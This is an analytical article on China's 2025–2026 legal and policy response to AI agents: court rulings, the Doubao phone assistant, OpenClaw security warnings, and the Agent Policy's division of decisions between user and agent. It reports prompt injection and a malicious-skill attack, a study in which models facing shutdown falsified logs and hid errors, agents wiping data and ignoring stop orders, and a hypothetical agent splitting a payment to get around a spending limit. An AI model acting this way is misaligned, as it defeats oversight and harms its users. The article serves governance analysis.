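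Payment firms have begun to prepare for agents that pay without confirmation. Under an industry convention of August 2026, they should sign agreements with users that set the limits of the AI agent's authority, according to *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (Du Chuan 杜川, 2026). An agreement that stated whether a 5,000 yuan limit applied to each payment or to the whole task would settle much of the argument above.

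### People who rely on what AI tells them

The Hangzhou ruling leaves some people without a remedy. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes how an AI offered a security guard a 100,000-yuan contract for his poetry and gave a date for the signing. The deal never materialised. Under the court's reasoning, he had no contract, because the AI could not make one and its provider had not tried to. To claim negligence, he would have had to prove fault and a loss, and disappointment hardly counts as a loss. The provider's warnings also help it against both claims, because they are evidence that it took care and they make the user's reliance look less reasonable.

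Some Chinese scholars would give AI a legal status. *人工智能自主交易行为的私法规制* (2024) proposes treating it as an "electronic legal person" that can declare a real intention and make valid transactions within a specified field. Acts outside that field would need approval from a human legal representative. The AI would normally pay for its breaches from its own property, and a court could also order changes to its program, the deletion of data or the AI's destruction. The security guard could then sue the AI, but a company could decide how much money its AI owns. If the AI's account were almost empty, a supplier would be worse off than with a claim against the company, and deleting the software would not compensate the supplier for its cartridges.

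In the court's view, duties of care protect users without making the chatbot a party. Cheng, quoted by Sixth Tone, wants judges to consider how seriously the content could affect users' rights when they decide whether a provider has met those duties. For AI agents, *大模型代理的风险治理* (Zhang Qinyu and Wang Shuyao, 张钦昱、王淑瑶, 2026) places the rights and obligations in the relationships among users, AI operators and third-party service providers, and describes the software as mainly filtering information and converting instructions.

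That answer works well for a purchase, where Article 48 identifies a company that can pay. It works less well when a business uses an AI assistant to serve customers and the assistant promises a refund the business never approved. The customer could argue that the business had chosen the assistant to speak for it, which Liang could not show. A Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), but a Chinese customer might not get the same result. Song Haiyan and Wang raise a more serious uncertainty about what care a provider owes when false output contributes to mental harm or death, especially among children, the elderly or the mentally vulnerable.

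The Supreme People's Court's published summary of the Court Opinion lists no rule on contracts that AI agents make. The drafters deliberately left questions open where they found no consensus, and the court plans to guide judges with reference cases until it has more experience. Meanwhile, a court hearing a dispute like the cartridge purchase will have to rely on an article written in 2018 and the Civil Code's rules on mistake.

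## December 2025 to April 2026: phone assistants and OpenClaw prompt official warnings

Liang's chatbot had no way to pay the 100,000 yuan it offered him, but on 1 December 2025 the Chinese phone maker ZTE began selling a handset whose assistant could open other companies' apps and press their buttons. By March 2026, Chinese users were also rushing to install OpenClaw, a free agent that can operate an entire computer. No Chinese rule dealt specifically with either product, and officials responded mostly with advice.

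### ByteDance's phone assistant

ZTE priced the handset, the Nubia M153, at 3,499 yuan and at first sold it only to developers and people in the industry (Li and Lv, 2025, *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant*). Its assistant, Doubao, comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. When a user gives Doubao a goal, it carries out the steps across several apps by simulating taps on the screen (Singapore Polytechnic, 2025, *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*). ByteDance built Doubao into the phone's operating system, so it can use an app without the app operator's cooperation. *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) compares this access to a master key.

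Within days, several apps limited use of the assistant. On 3 December users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out when Doubao tried to run it. Two large state banks asked customers, through their apps, to turn the assistant off before continuing, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment service Alipay also blocked or restricted the phone. Tencent denied targeting the phone, as Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) notes, and WeChat attributed the logouts to its security controls.

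ByteDance made some concessions. On 6 December it said it would stop the phone from collecting rewards that apps offer to human users, Tech Edition (2025) reported, and it also restricted the assistant in finance and games. Some media claimed regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source familiar with the matter called this untrue, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). Sacks heard from industry contacts in Beijing that regulators were watching the phone in use before deciding how to intervene.

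### Whose permission an agent needs

The phone's owner had allowed Doubao to use the apps and could have pressed the same buttons by hand. If the owner's permission is enough, an app that blocks the agent is interfering with customers' use of their own accounts. Some observers suspected that the app companies were mainly protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had taken a bite out of "someone else's cake". App developers fear losing data, traffic and advertising revenue, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest printer cartridge ignores the adverts.

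The app operators also had more legitimate reasons to object. Banks could not distinguish the agent's taps from the customer's, which makes fraud harder to detect, and payment firms may have to pay for unauthorised transactions. An agent that reads a chat also sees other people's messages, and the user cannot give permission on their behalf.

Users also may not fully understand what they are permitting. In a widely shared video, one user found that their bank balance was visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. Sacks also describes a Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute study of six phones with AI agents. The agents read private content on the screen and acted on it without notifying the user, using accessibility permissions meant to help disabled people operate a phone. Some phones switched the permission off after the task, but others left it on after ordering a taxi.

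Frost & Sullivan's *White Paper on the Governance of Invasive Agents* (2026) calls agents "invasive" if they bypass an app's official interface. Calling them that presumes that the operator's consent is necessary, but the consultancy's warning about unclear responsibility is sound. If the agent in the cartridge example had paid by simulating taps, the payment firm's records might show that the office worker pressed the button ten times.

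An operator can avoid this by opening a separate interface for agents. The map service Gaode and the office software Feishu support the Model Context Protocol, a common method, introduced by the US company Anthropic in 2024, of connecting AI to other programs, but the booking platform Meituan does not. Such an interface lets an operator record that a request came from software, which would help in a later dispute. But if agents may use only that interface, a large platform can also shut out agents that compete with its own. When Sacks wrote in March 2026, regulators had not decided whether the user's permission was enough.

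### A free agent on the user's own computer

OpenClaw raised a different problem because no company had to sell it or run it for the user. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it and published the code for anyone to download. He designed it to let a language model control files, run commands and use messaging apps, according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026). The software stores information from earlier work and can act without being prompted. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code written by other people.

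Chinese users called OpenClaw the "lobster", after its logo, and called installing it "raising lobsters". Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) shows a "lobster market" outside the headquarters of the search company Baidu. The main Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation, according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). The cities of Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support OpenClaw's use, according to *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026), and Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) mentions financial incentives from several local governments. AIIA (2026), a Chinese AI industry alliance, describes pilot projects in finance, manufacturing and government.

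The features that make the agent useful also make losing control of it dangerous. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page the agent reads (a "prompt injection") or put malicious code in a skill. The agent can also cause harm without an attacker. According to Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), the text of an official warning to industry, OpenClaw may misunderstand an instruction and publish a factory's confidential production data on the internet.

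### The official warnings

China's industrial cybersecurity response team issued the first warning on 5 February 2026, telling organisations that badly configured OpenClaw installations exposed them to attack. The date comes from *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* by NTD, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile". A day later the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published "six dos and six don'ts" through its vulnerability database, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports.

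Even the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, issued a safety manual (MLex, *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*, 2026). By 22 March officials were setting separate expectations for users, companies, cloud services and developers (MLex, *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention*, 2026). CGTN's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) gives the advice to ordinary users. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, then drafted guidelines for organisations whose staff install such agents themselves, which is known as the "shadow agent" problem in Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026).

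| Date in 2026 | Issuing body | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CNCERT | Organisations and individuals: tighten network controls, protect passwords and keys, check the source of plug-ins, install security updates |
| 11 March | MIIT's vulnerability database | Companies, state bodies and individuals: grant the fewest permissions the task needs, have a person confirm important operations, keep detailed logs |
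| 12 March | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Industrial firms: in principle give OpenClaw no system-level rights, assess and approve any exception, never connect it directly to control networks |
| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | Users: beware of hijacked devices, stolen data, malicious plug-ins and excessive permissions |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China | Ordinary users: install it on a separate device or in an isolated environment, not on an everyday work computer |
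| 31 March | TC260 (draft) | Organisations: manage the risks of agents that their users install |

MIIT's database team prepared the full list with agent providers and cybersecurity firms, and it gives more detailed advice for particular settings. In offices, it advises companies to run OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, ban unapproved installations and keep complete operating logs. It says software developers should withhold administrator rights and require human approval for important operations, and individuals should limit the agent to the folders it needs. For financial trading, MIIT warned that an agent could keep placing orders if nothing stops it, and recommended human review and an automatic cut-off. Such a cut-off could also have stopped the ten cartridge payments, but an office buying stationery might not look for it in the advice for traders.

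State bodies also received stricter instructions in private. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, were sent notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns*. Reuters, in a report reposted by MEXC, reported that regulators had told staff at state-owned companies to avoid the software altogether, in some cases even on their own phones. A source at a government agency said there was no outright ban there, only a warning about the risks and an instruction not to install it. Meanwhile, some local governments were still paying people to adopt it.

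### Who answers for free software

Most of the advice left users to choose the agent's permissions, inspect its skills, update it and keep the logs. Someone who downloads OpenClaw and runs it at home is not offering a service to the public, so they are not a provider under the 2023 measures on generative AI. Steinberger wrote the code but does not operate users' copies. A Chinese model company may supply the text that the agent turns into commands, and can be a provider of that text, but it does not decide which folders the agent may open.

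Cloud companies are easier to hold responsible because they offer OpenClaw ready to run and the Cybersecurity Law already applies to them as network operators. Deputies to the National People's Congress reminded such platforms of their safety responsibilities, according to GMT8 Press' *National People's Congress representatives pay attention to raising crayfish* (2026). The guidance of 22 March also included recommendations for cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026).

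These warnings were advice, so ignoring one was not in itself an offence, but they could still matter in court. The Hangzhou court had judged the chatbot company's care partly against the technical measures usual in its industry. A company that gave OpenClaw administrator rights after MIIT had advised against it would have trouble showing similar care.

Holding individuals to the same standard would be harsh. MIIT told users to review a skill's code before installing it, but few people can. In *SkillJect*, an experiment summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, researchers hid malicious code in a skill's helper scripts and wrote innocent-looking instructions to trigger it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder method.

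An employer may be held responsible for a shadow agent it does not know about. If an employee's own copy of OpenClaw sends a customer's file to a stranger, the customer will complain to the company, whose logs may record only the employee's user account.

### TC260's research and proposed standards

The warnings mostly concerned one product, but TC260 was also studying agents in general. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists the release of a technical report on AI agents at the committee's meeting in Zhuhai on 31 March. Such reports are research to help the committee prepare standards, according to the foreword to a companion report on industrial robots, so companies do not have to follow them.

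The 90-page report on agents sorts risks by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and action. In the cartridge purchase, perception failed when the agent misread the seller's page, and planning failed when it split the order to get around the limit. It acted by making the ten payments. If the agent stored the split in memory as a successful method, it could cause a further problem by using it again.

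TC260 identified 11 threats across these capabilities and proposed countermeasures. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, the committee concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread through a system. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and range of behaviour, and ways to intervene in the system. Concordia AI interprets these measures as showing some concern about people losing control of agents.

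The committee also proposed eight standards and prioritized six for the next one to two years. A general security framework for agents is first on the list. Others cover security testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and the classification of applications by security. Connections between agents raise the problem of matching two companies' logs. Identity standards addressed this problem in June.

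At the same meeting, the CAC proposed a mandatory standard for agent applications, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards project in China. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile would lead the drafting. The proposal covers agents on phones, computers or cloud servers that use system or local tools to carry out tasks. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have to provide for agent identification, control over permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs and an emergency shutdown. This would move much of this work from the person installing the agent to the companies that make and run it. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and binding rules might hinder innovation.

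Another proposed standard covers the data that agents handle. It calls for checks while the agent is running, for example before it uses a tool or writes to long-term memory. An agent's summary of a confidential file needs the same protection as the file. In high-impact cases, such as work for state authorities, two people might have to verify an operation.

Both the March warnings and the proposed mandatory standard rely on logs, but an agent may be able to alter its own logs. AI Safety in China reports that researchers at China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could complete its task only through malicious action. Eight models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When an agent perceived that it might be shut down, it could falsify logs and hide errors to keep operating. Because the test offered no honest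 way to finish the task, the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work, but the results are a good reason to store logs where the agent cannot edit them.

### Ethics review before a project starts

On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they go ahead. An institution may instead send a project to an outside service centre for review. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final Article 9 drops this qualification.

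Certain high-risk projects need an additional expert review. Under Article 11, a service centre may carry out either review, but not both for the same project. China's general rules on science ethics review, issued in 2023, list three kinds of AI project for expert review: human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. The same kinds of project are the most likely to need expert review under the new measures. An agent that controls factory machinery could fall into the last group, but one that buys cartridges probably would not.

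Ethics review makes an institution examine a project before anyone knows what harm it might cause, so it could catch a badly designed spending limit early. Much depends on how reviewers assess risks and what skills they have, and two government-linked institutes plan standards for both. A company that only installs OpenClaw may not think it needs a review, and a committee cannot review an agent that an employee has installed without telling anyone.

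## May 2026: a national policy divides decisions between user and agent

On 8 May 2026, five weeks after the ethics measures, the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) published China's first national policy written for AI agents. The spring's warnings had mostly told people how to deal with one popular product, but the Agent Policy covers agents of every kind. Item 6 addresses which decisions an agent may make without asking anyone, a question the older rules had left out.

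### A policy that mostly promotes agents

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the agencies wrote the policy to carry out the State Council's AI Plus plan, which sets ambitious adoption targets. The government had also begun to treat agents as a strategic industry. In late April, its foreign-investment reviewers blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

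The policy has 38 numbered items. The first four concern technology and standards, the next ten security, and the last five the wider industry. The 19 in between each describe a field where the agencies want agents used, from power grids to preparing court files. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks the agencies were writing for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for trials and rollouts. His list omits ordinary users, although item 6 is about them. His comments appear in PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Caixin's reporting.

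The agencies define an agent as an intelligent system that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute. In the Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the word for "autonomous" (自主) appears once, before the whole list. The agencies set no minimum level of autonomy, whereas the 2025 AI Agent Index counted tool calls. A chatbot character that only talks probably falls outside the definition because it executes nothing, but an assistant that fills in forms and waits for someone to press "send" might or might not qualify.

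On the day the policy was published, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) named three risks: privacy leaks (隐私泄露), unauthorised operations (越权操作) and loss of control over an agent's behaviour (行为失控). In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the official attributes all three to agents' high autonomy and high permissions. The phone assistants that read private messages on the screen are an example of the first risk. The other two often occur together. In *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, Li Xinling (李新玲, 2026) reports a case described by Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University. A student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky tests, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data.

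The Chinese term for an unauthorised operation, 越权, means exceeding one's authority, and people also apply it to officials and managers. A rule against unauthorised operations therefore requires someone to first define the limits of an agent's authority.

### Three classes of decision

Item 6 is only two sentences long in the English translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The agencies call for clear boundaries between three classes of decision, and for clarity about the permissions involved:

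- decisions reserved exclusively for the user
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may take on its own

The policy also preserves the user's right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them, and it bars the agent from going beyond what the user has authorised. All this is subject to the law and social morality, so a user can't make an illegal act acceptable by authorising it.

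The English version from Geopolitechs ties users' right to know and final say to the agent's autonomous actions, while the PolicyCN version gives users both without mentioning any class of decisions. Both versions include the ban on exceeding the user's authorisation. A Chinese paraphrase in 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on a technology news site, also includes the ban and applies it to the operations an agent carries out (执行操作).

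The narrower version of the final say is easier to make sense of, because the user needs a separate power to overrule the agent only when it acts alone. The user already makes the reserved decisions, and the agent must get permission before making those that need authorisation. An autonomous decision under item 6 therefore stands only as long as the user doesn't object.

Authorisation both permits particular acts, such as a payment, and limits what the agent may do on its own. An agent comparing printer cartridges needs no separate permission to open a seller's page, but reading the office's personnel files would fall outside the task the worker gave it.

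Item 6 refers only to the *user's* authorisation, so the app companies can't cite it in their dispute with ByteDance over its phone assistant, though it doesn't resolve that dispute. Chinese courts have in some cases required "dual authorisation" (双重授权), meaning that a company that reaches a platform's data through a user's account needs consent from both the platform and the user. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an essay in Yicai, objects that judges developed this idea for particular disputes about unfair competition. Extending it to agents would make it unlawful for an agent to make a click that its user could lawfully make. The essay points to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law as amended in 2025, which prohibits improper ways of getting another company's data, such as deception or evading technical safeguards, but does not require the platform's consent in advance. Platforms may still find that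 wording useful, because an agent that gets around a block is arguably evading a safeguard.

### The cartridges again

The agencies give no examples of the three classes. Geopolitechs lists the kind of product question that now needs an answer: whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans. For the invented cartridge purchase, a plausible sorting would be this:

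| Decision | Likely class | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How many cartridges to buy, and the most to spend | Reserved for the user | The worker chose ten cartridges and 5,000 yuan |
| Which page to read, and what it means | Agent alone | The agent mistook boxes of ten for single cartridges |
| Paying the seller | Needs authorisation | The worker authorised payment in advance, up to the limit |
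| What to do when the limit blocks an order | Reserved for the user | The agent split the order into ten payments |

The last row is the most debatable, but it makes sense to reserve that decision for the user, because an agent that can choose what to do about a spending limit effectively has no limit. At a Chinese computing conference that Li Xinling covered, one speaker proposed that AI may call on tools but may not widen its own permissions.

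The misreading was an error in a decision the agent was entitled to make, and Item 6 doesn't protect against such errors. If the agent had bought ten cartridges in the wrong colour for 4,800 yuan, it would have stayed within its authorisation, but the office still couldn't have printed anything.

The payments did exceed the authorisation, even though each one respected the limit. The worker had authorised 5,000 yuan in total. After the first payment only 200 yuan of that remained, so the second payment overshot it by 4,600 yuan, and by the tenth the agent had spent 43,000 yuan too much. (The first payment, as it happens, bought exactly what the office needed.)

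The same thing can happen with permissions that don't involve money. An agent allowed to open a customer's record to answer that customer's question is not allowed to copy the whole database one record at a time, but a system that checks each request separately would let it.

A provider could reply that the authorisation was whatever the worker typed into the settings, and that those settings limited each payment. Neither English version of item 6 makes clear whether the recorded setting or the instruction behind it defines the scope of an authorisation. All ten payments complied with the setting, but nine went against the instruction. Using the instruction seems better here, partly because the system had already refused the purchase as too expensive before the agent put it through in pieces.

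Better software could prevent this dispute. 虎嗅网 describes permissions that a computer can check, with fields for the person the agent acts for, the budget and the expiry date. The permission shrinks as the agent uses it and lapses when the task ends. A budget for the whole task would have blocked the second payment.

The article also proposes that when one agent passes work to another, the second agent's permission must lie within the first's. This rule can still reproduce the cartridge problem. If the purchasing agent hired ten helpers and gave each a budget of 5,000 yuan, every helper's permission would lie within the original one, but together they could spend 50,000. To prevent this, the helpers would have to share a single budget.

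### Manipulation and guardrails

A user's authorisation means little if the agent manipulated them into giving it. In item 5, the agencies want to stop agents from using their data advantage or human-like behaviour to spread harmful values or practise "algorithmic exploitation", which the agencies don't define. They also warn of addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. Suppose an agent chats every evening with a lonely pensioner and then asks whether it may order a massage chair. If the pensioner agrees, the agent has formally satisfied item 6, so of the two items, only item 5 would provide grounds for an objection.

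The rest of item 5 is broader and vaguer. The agencies promise faster work on laws and ethical norms, coordinated with the ethics reviews introduced in April. They also want agents to conform to mainstream social values, with help from professional institutions that have their own content and review systems. This resembles the older rules on what chatbots may generate. Mainstream values could matter a good deal for an agent that writes posts or recommends news, but it is unclear what they require of one that buys stationery.

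In item 7, the agencies call for limits to be enforced technically, through embedded rules and "behavioural guardrails" (行为围栏, literally fences) that keep agents within the law in public, private and specialised settings. They also want verifiable records of what agents do, a provision that June's identity standards expanded.

A rule can be inside the agent, as an instruction to the model, or outside it, in a separate program that checks each action before it happens. The trade publication CBINEWS (2026) notes in *当智能体自主行动，责任该由谁承担？* that telling an agent not to touch something isn't the same as stopping it. 虎嗅网 calls the training of the model a soft constraint and the outside check a hard one. The outside program can delay a risky action or require a person to confirm it.

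*当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (Cui Shuang 崔爽, 2026) describes a February case in which a company executive connected OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the software compressed its record of the conversation to save space and lost the instruction. It then began deleting emails in bulk. The executive told it several times to stop, without immediate effect, and finally had to shut down the computer by hand.

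In the terms of item 6, the executive had clearly made deletion a decision that needs authorisation. The instruction failed because it existed only in the agent's memory. A mail program that required the owner's click before deleting anything would have enforced the rule even if the agent forgot it. Fu Shan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology draws a different lesson from the case, that systems should be able to tell an agent's actions from its user's. The two remedies can be combined, since the mail program could then apply the stricter rule only to the agent.

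Guardrails require someone to think of the rule first. Landry Signé (2026) of the Brookings Institution, whose argument appears in Chinese as *从管模型到管行为*, accepts that monitoring an agent while it runs can intercept known violations, but notes that this depends on rules set in advance. Narrow permissions, logs and human confirmation also reduce the risk, though an agent can still take an unexpected route within its authorisation. The 5,000-yuan limit was itself a guardrail, and it worked as designed both when it blocked the large order and when it let the ten small ones through.

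### Who draws the boundaries

In Item 6, the agencies call for the three classes to be defined, but they don't name who should define them in either English version. Regulators could do it through standards, and the policy also gives them a role in deciding where agents may work in sensitive industries. Employers could define the classes for their staff. Users could do it in a settings menu, though they may never open it.

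Providers will probably do most of the dividing, because they decide what the product asks about before anyone buys it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capabilities. If that is right, a provider that lets its agent pay without asking has chosen to do so, and can't excuse it as a natural result of progress in AI. The agencies come close to this view in item 13, where they want platforms and service providers to write fair user agreements that set out each side's rights and responsibilities. But a provider that writes the agreement can also move almost any decision into the authorised class by adding a sentence and having the user tick a box.

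In a workplace, "the user" may mean both the office worker who gives the agent its task and the company whose money it spends. If the worker had told the agent to go ahead and spend 48,000 yuan, the agent would have stayed within the worker's authorisation but broken the company's rules. A policy that protects the final say of "users" needs to specify which of them has it, and the company will presumably insist that it does.

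The agencies also did not specify how detailed an authorisation must be. The Yicai essay's example of a clear, specific instruction is to look up tomorrow morning's flights from Beijing to Hangzhou and book a window seat. The essay concedes that a blanket permission, given once, may not match what a later task requires, and that this will be hard to sort out in a dispute. Signé sees a trade-off between permissions so detailed that they cancel the time the agent saves and permissions so broad that they leave room for surprises. "Keep the office supplied" would let the agent do almost anything with the stationery budget. "Buy ten cartridges of this model, for no more than 5,000 yuan in total, by Friday" takes a few seconds longer to write and would have made the excess obvious.

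Even careful wording can be ambiguous. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the payment company Ant Group, said at the conference where Xu spoke that agents work mainly through natural language, which is too ambiguous to define the limits of control precisely. The worker's "5,000 yuan" was ambiguous in this way.

In September the Cyber Security Association of China began work with Ant Group and others on two standards. Under one of them, as Cui Shuang describes it, an agent would receive a permission when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends, though someone would still have to define the task.

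### A final say over something already done

The user's final say could mean a right to veto an action beforehand, to stop it while it is under way, or to reverse it afterward. The difference hardly matters for many office tasks, because a user can simply cancel a booking if the agent chooses the wrong meeting room. A payment is harder to reverse, because the seller has to agree or a court has to order it. If the agent deletes a file that has no backup or sends a confidential document to a stranger, the user can't undo it.

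When an act can't be undone, the user has a real final say only if they can veto it beforehand. The agencies could have asked for this by sorting decisions by reversibility, so that an agent always stops before an irreversible step, however small it looks. Sorting by price alone would class deleting a free photo album as trivial. Neither English version of item 6 contains a test of reversibility.

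The stop button is unreliable because, as Signé warns, agents act far faster than people can intervene. The executive with the mailbox gave several orders to stop that had no immediate effect. The ten cartridge payments might have taken a few seconds. A message to the worker after the tenth would have respected the right to know, but it would have come too late for the final say, and the worker could only have complained. A delay helps more, because if the payment system had held every order after the first for an hour, the worker would have had a chance to notice the other nine before they went through.

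### Whether the final say protects users or exposes them

The main objection to item 6 is that it may harm the people it is meant to protect. If users always have the final say, a company can answer every complaint by saying the user could have refused. The user is then responsible for acts that nobody in their position could realistically have checked.

If the agent had asked before each payment, the worker would have seen a first request for 4,800 yuan, the expected amount, and approved it. The second request would have looked the same, and the worker could easily have taken it for a repeat after a failed payment. Each request shows the person the same partial information that the payment system had, so the person is likely to make the same mistake. Ten approvals would also have ruined the company's case against the payment firm.

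Even attentive users find some requests hard to judge. Signé observes that people can't fully understand why an agent calls one software interface rather than another, so they can't judge whether to approve such a call. Greater reliability may make checking worse. According to figures Signé cites, agents' accuracy at computer tasks rose from 12% to 66.3% in 2025, about six percentage points below the human average. Users stay alert when an agent fails one task in three, but probably not when it fails one in a thousand, and they are no better placed to catch that rare failure.

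Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (私隱專員公署, 2026) published a checklist in August, based on a practice guide that TC260 had issued in July. The commissioner tells those who adopt agents to understand the technology thoroughly, follow recent developments in the project they plan to use, and verify that the installation files are genuine and complete. A company with an IT department can do this, but it is already a lot of work for someone who wants help booking a train ticket.

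Asking for approval less often would help. CBINEWS argues that a human check before every action would remove most of the value of autonomy, and that people should instead set limits and let the agent decide within them. The worker is much better at setting a 5,000 yuan limit once than at judging ten payment requests in a row. When the agent does have to ask, the request should show the whole transaction. Almost anyone would have stopped if the request had read "this is the second payment of ten, for 48,000 yuan in total".

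Defenders of item 6 can also reply that clear permissions limit what a user can be blamed for. The Yicai essay draws an analogy to the Civil Code's rules on human agents, whose acts bind the person they represent when they act within their authority. What an AI agent does within the user's instructions would count as the user's act, but if it invents instructions or fakes clicks, it exceeds that authority. The writer adds that this is only an analogy and gives the software no legal status, which keeps it compatible with the Hangzhou court's ruling. Under this analogy, the company would be responsible for the first box of cartridges but could fairly question why it should answer to the provider for the other nine.

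The wording of item 6 supports this reply. Both English versions give users a right to know and a power to decide, and neither mentions a duty to check. A court that blamed the worker merely for not using the final say would be treating this protection as an obligation. Shareholders likewise have a right to vote, but they don't become liable for the company's debts by not voting.

The reply is weaker against the seller than against the provider, because the seller never saw the worker's instructions and received ten valid orders. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's police ministry, told Li Xinling that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so responsibility must end with the people, organisations or platforms behind it. Several parties could therefore be responsible, and the terms of the permission are one of the few things that could help decide between them. Those terms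 protect the user only if they are narrow, and the provider usually drafts them. A worker who has ticked "allow this agent to shop for me" has, on paper, authorised all hundred cartridges.

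## May to July 2026: supervision by risk, and which rules bind

A user who allows an agent to shop for them has almost certainly not tested it. In items 11 to 14 of the Agent Policy, the three agencies assign the checking to regulators in sensitive fields and mostly to the companies themselves elsewhere. These items do not bind companies by themselves. A separate, binding set of rules on AI companions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, and several large apps closed their customised characters at about the same time. Some secondary accounts mistakenly give that date for the Agent Policy.

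### Supervision by field

Item 11 sorts agents by "application scenarios and potential impacts" (Geopolitechs' translation). In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator jointly decide which uses to allow, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields (the agencies' examples are daily entertainment and office work), companies assess their own compliance and report information, platforms supervise the agents they offer, and the industry regulates itself.

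The agencies don't explain how to classify an agent that works in several fields. The agent that bought the cartridges does office work, so its provider would check it and no regulator would need to. But it also makes payments, so a financial regulator might classify it differently. This problem will be common, since the same general-purpose agent can draft a memo and then submit a medical insurance claim.

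Earlier AI rules relied on filing, security assessments and orders to correct a service, whereas recalls come from product law. Under Article 1206 of the Civil Code, a producer or seller that discovers a defect after a product has gone into circulation must promptly take remedial steps, such as warning people or recalling it. The Hangzhou court classed a general chatbot as a service, so it is uncertain how far product law applies to an agent that runs online. It would apply more clearly to an agent built into a car. In practice, a provider that runs an agent on its own servers can quickly replace it for every customer, but nobody can retrieve the copies of OpenClaw that people have already downloaded.

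Sorting agents by field makes most sense if ordinary limits can contain them. According to Geopolitechs, many American experts worry about agents that get around limits on their resources or acquire more. Many Chinese experts reply that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and access controls, or shut the system down. If they are right, the main remaining risk is the damage an agent could do within its limits, and its field is a fair guide to how much that would be.

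The cartridge purchase is a small counterexample. Buying stationery is not a sensitive task, yet the agent got past the credit ceiling the office had set. An agent's permissions may predict the harm it can do better than its field does. For example, an office agent with access to the company's bank account is more dangerous than a hospital agent that can only read the canteen menu.

### Which sectors count as sensitive

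Item 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors. Summaries sometimes take them from item 3, where the agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security (Sinocism's translation names the same four fields). But item 11 doesn't refer to those fields, and the two items give regulators different tools. A mandatory standard sets technical requirements that every product it covers must meet. Under item 11, regulators would decide whether agents may do a particular job, and could ask for a filing or order a recall.

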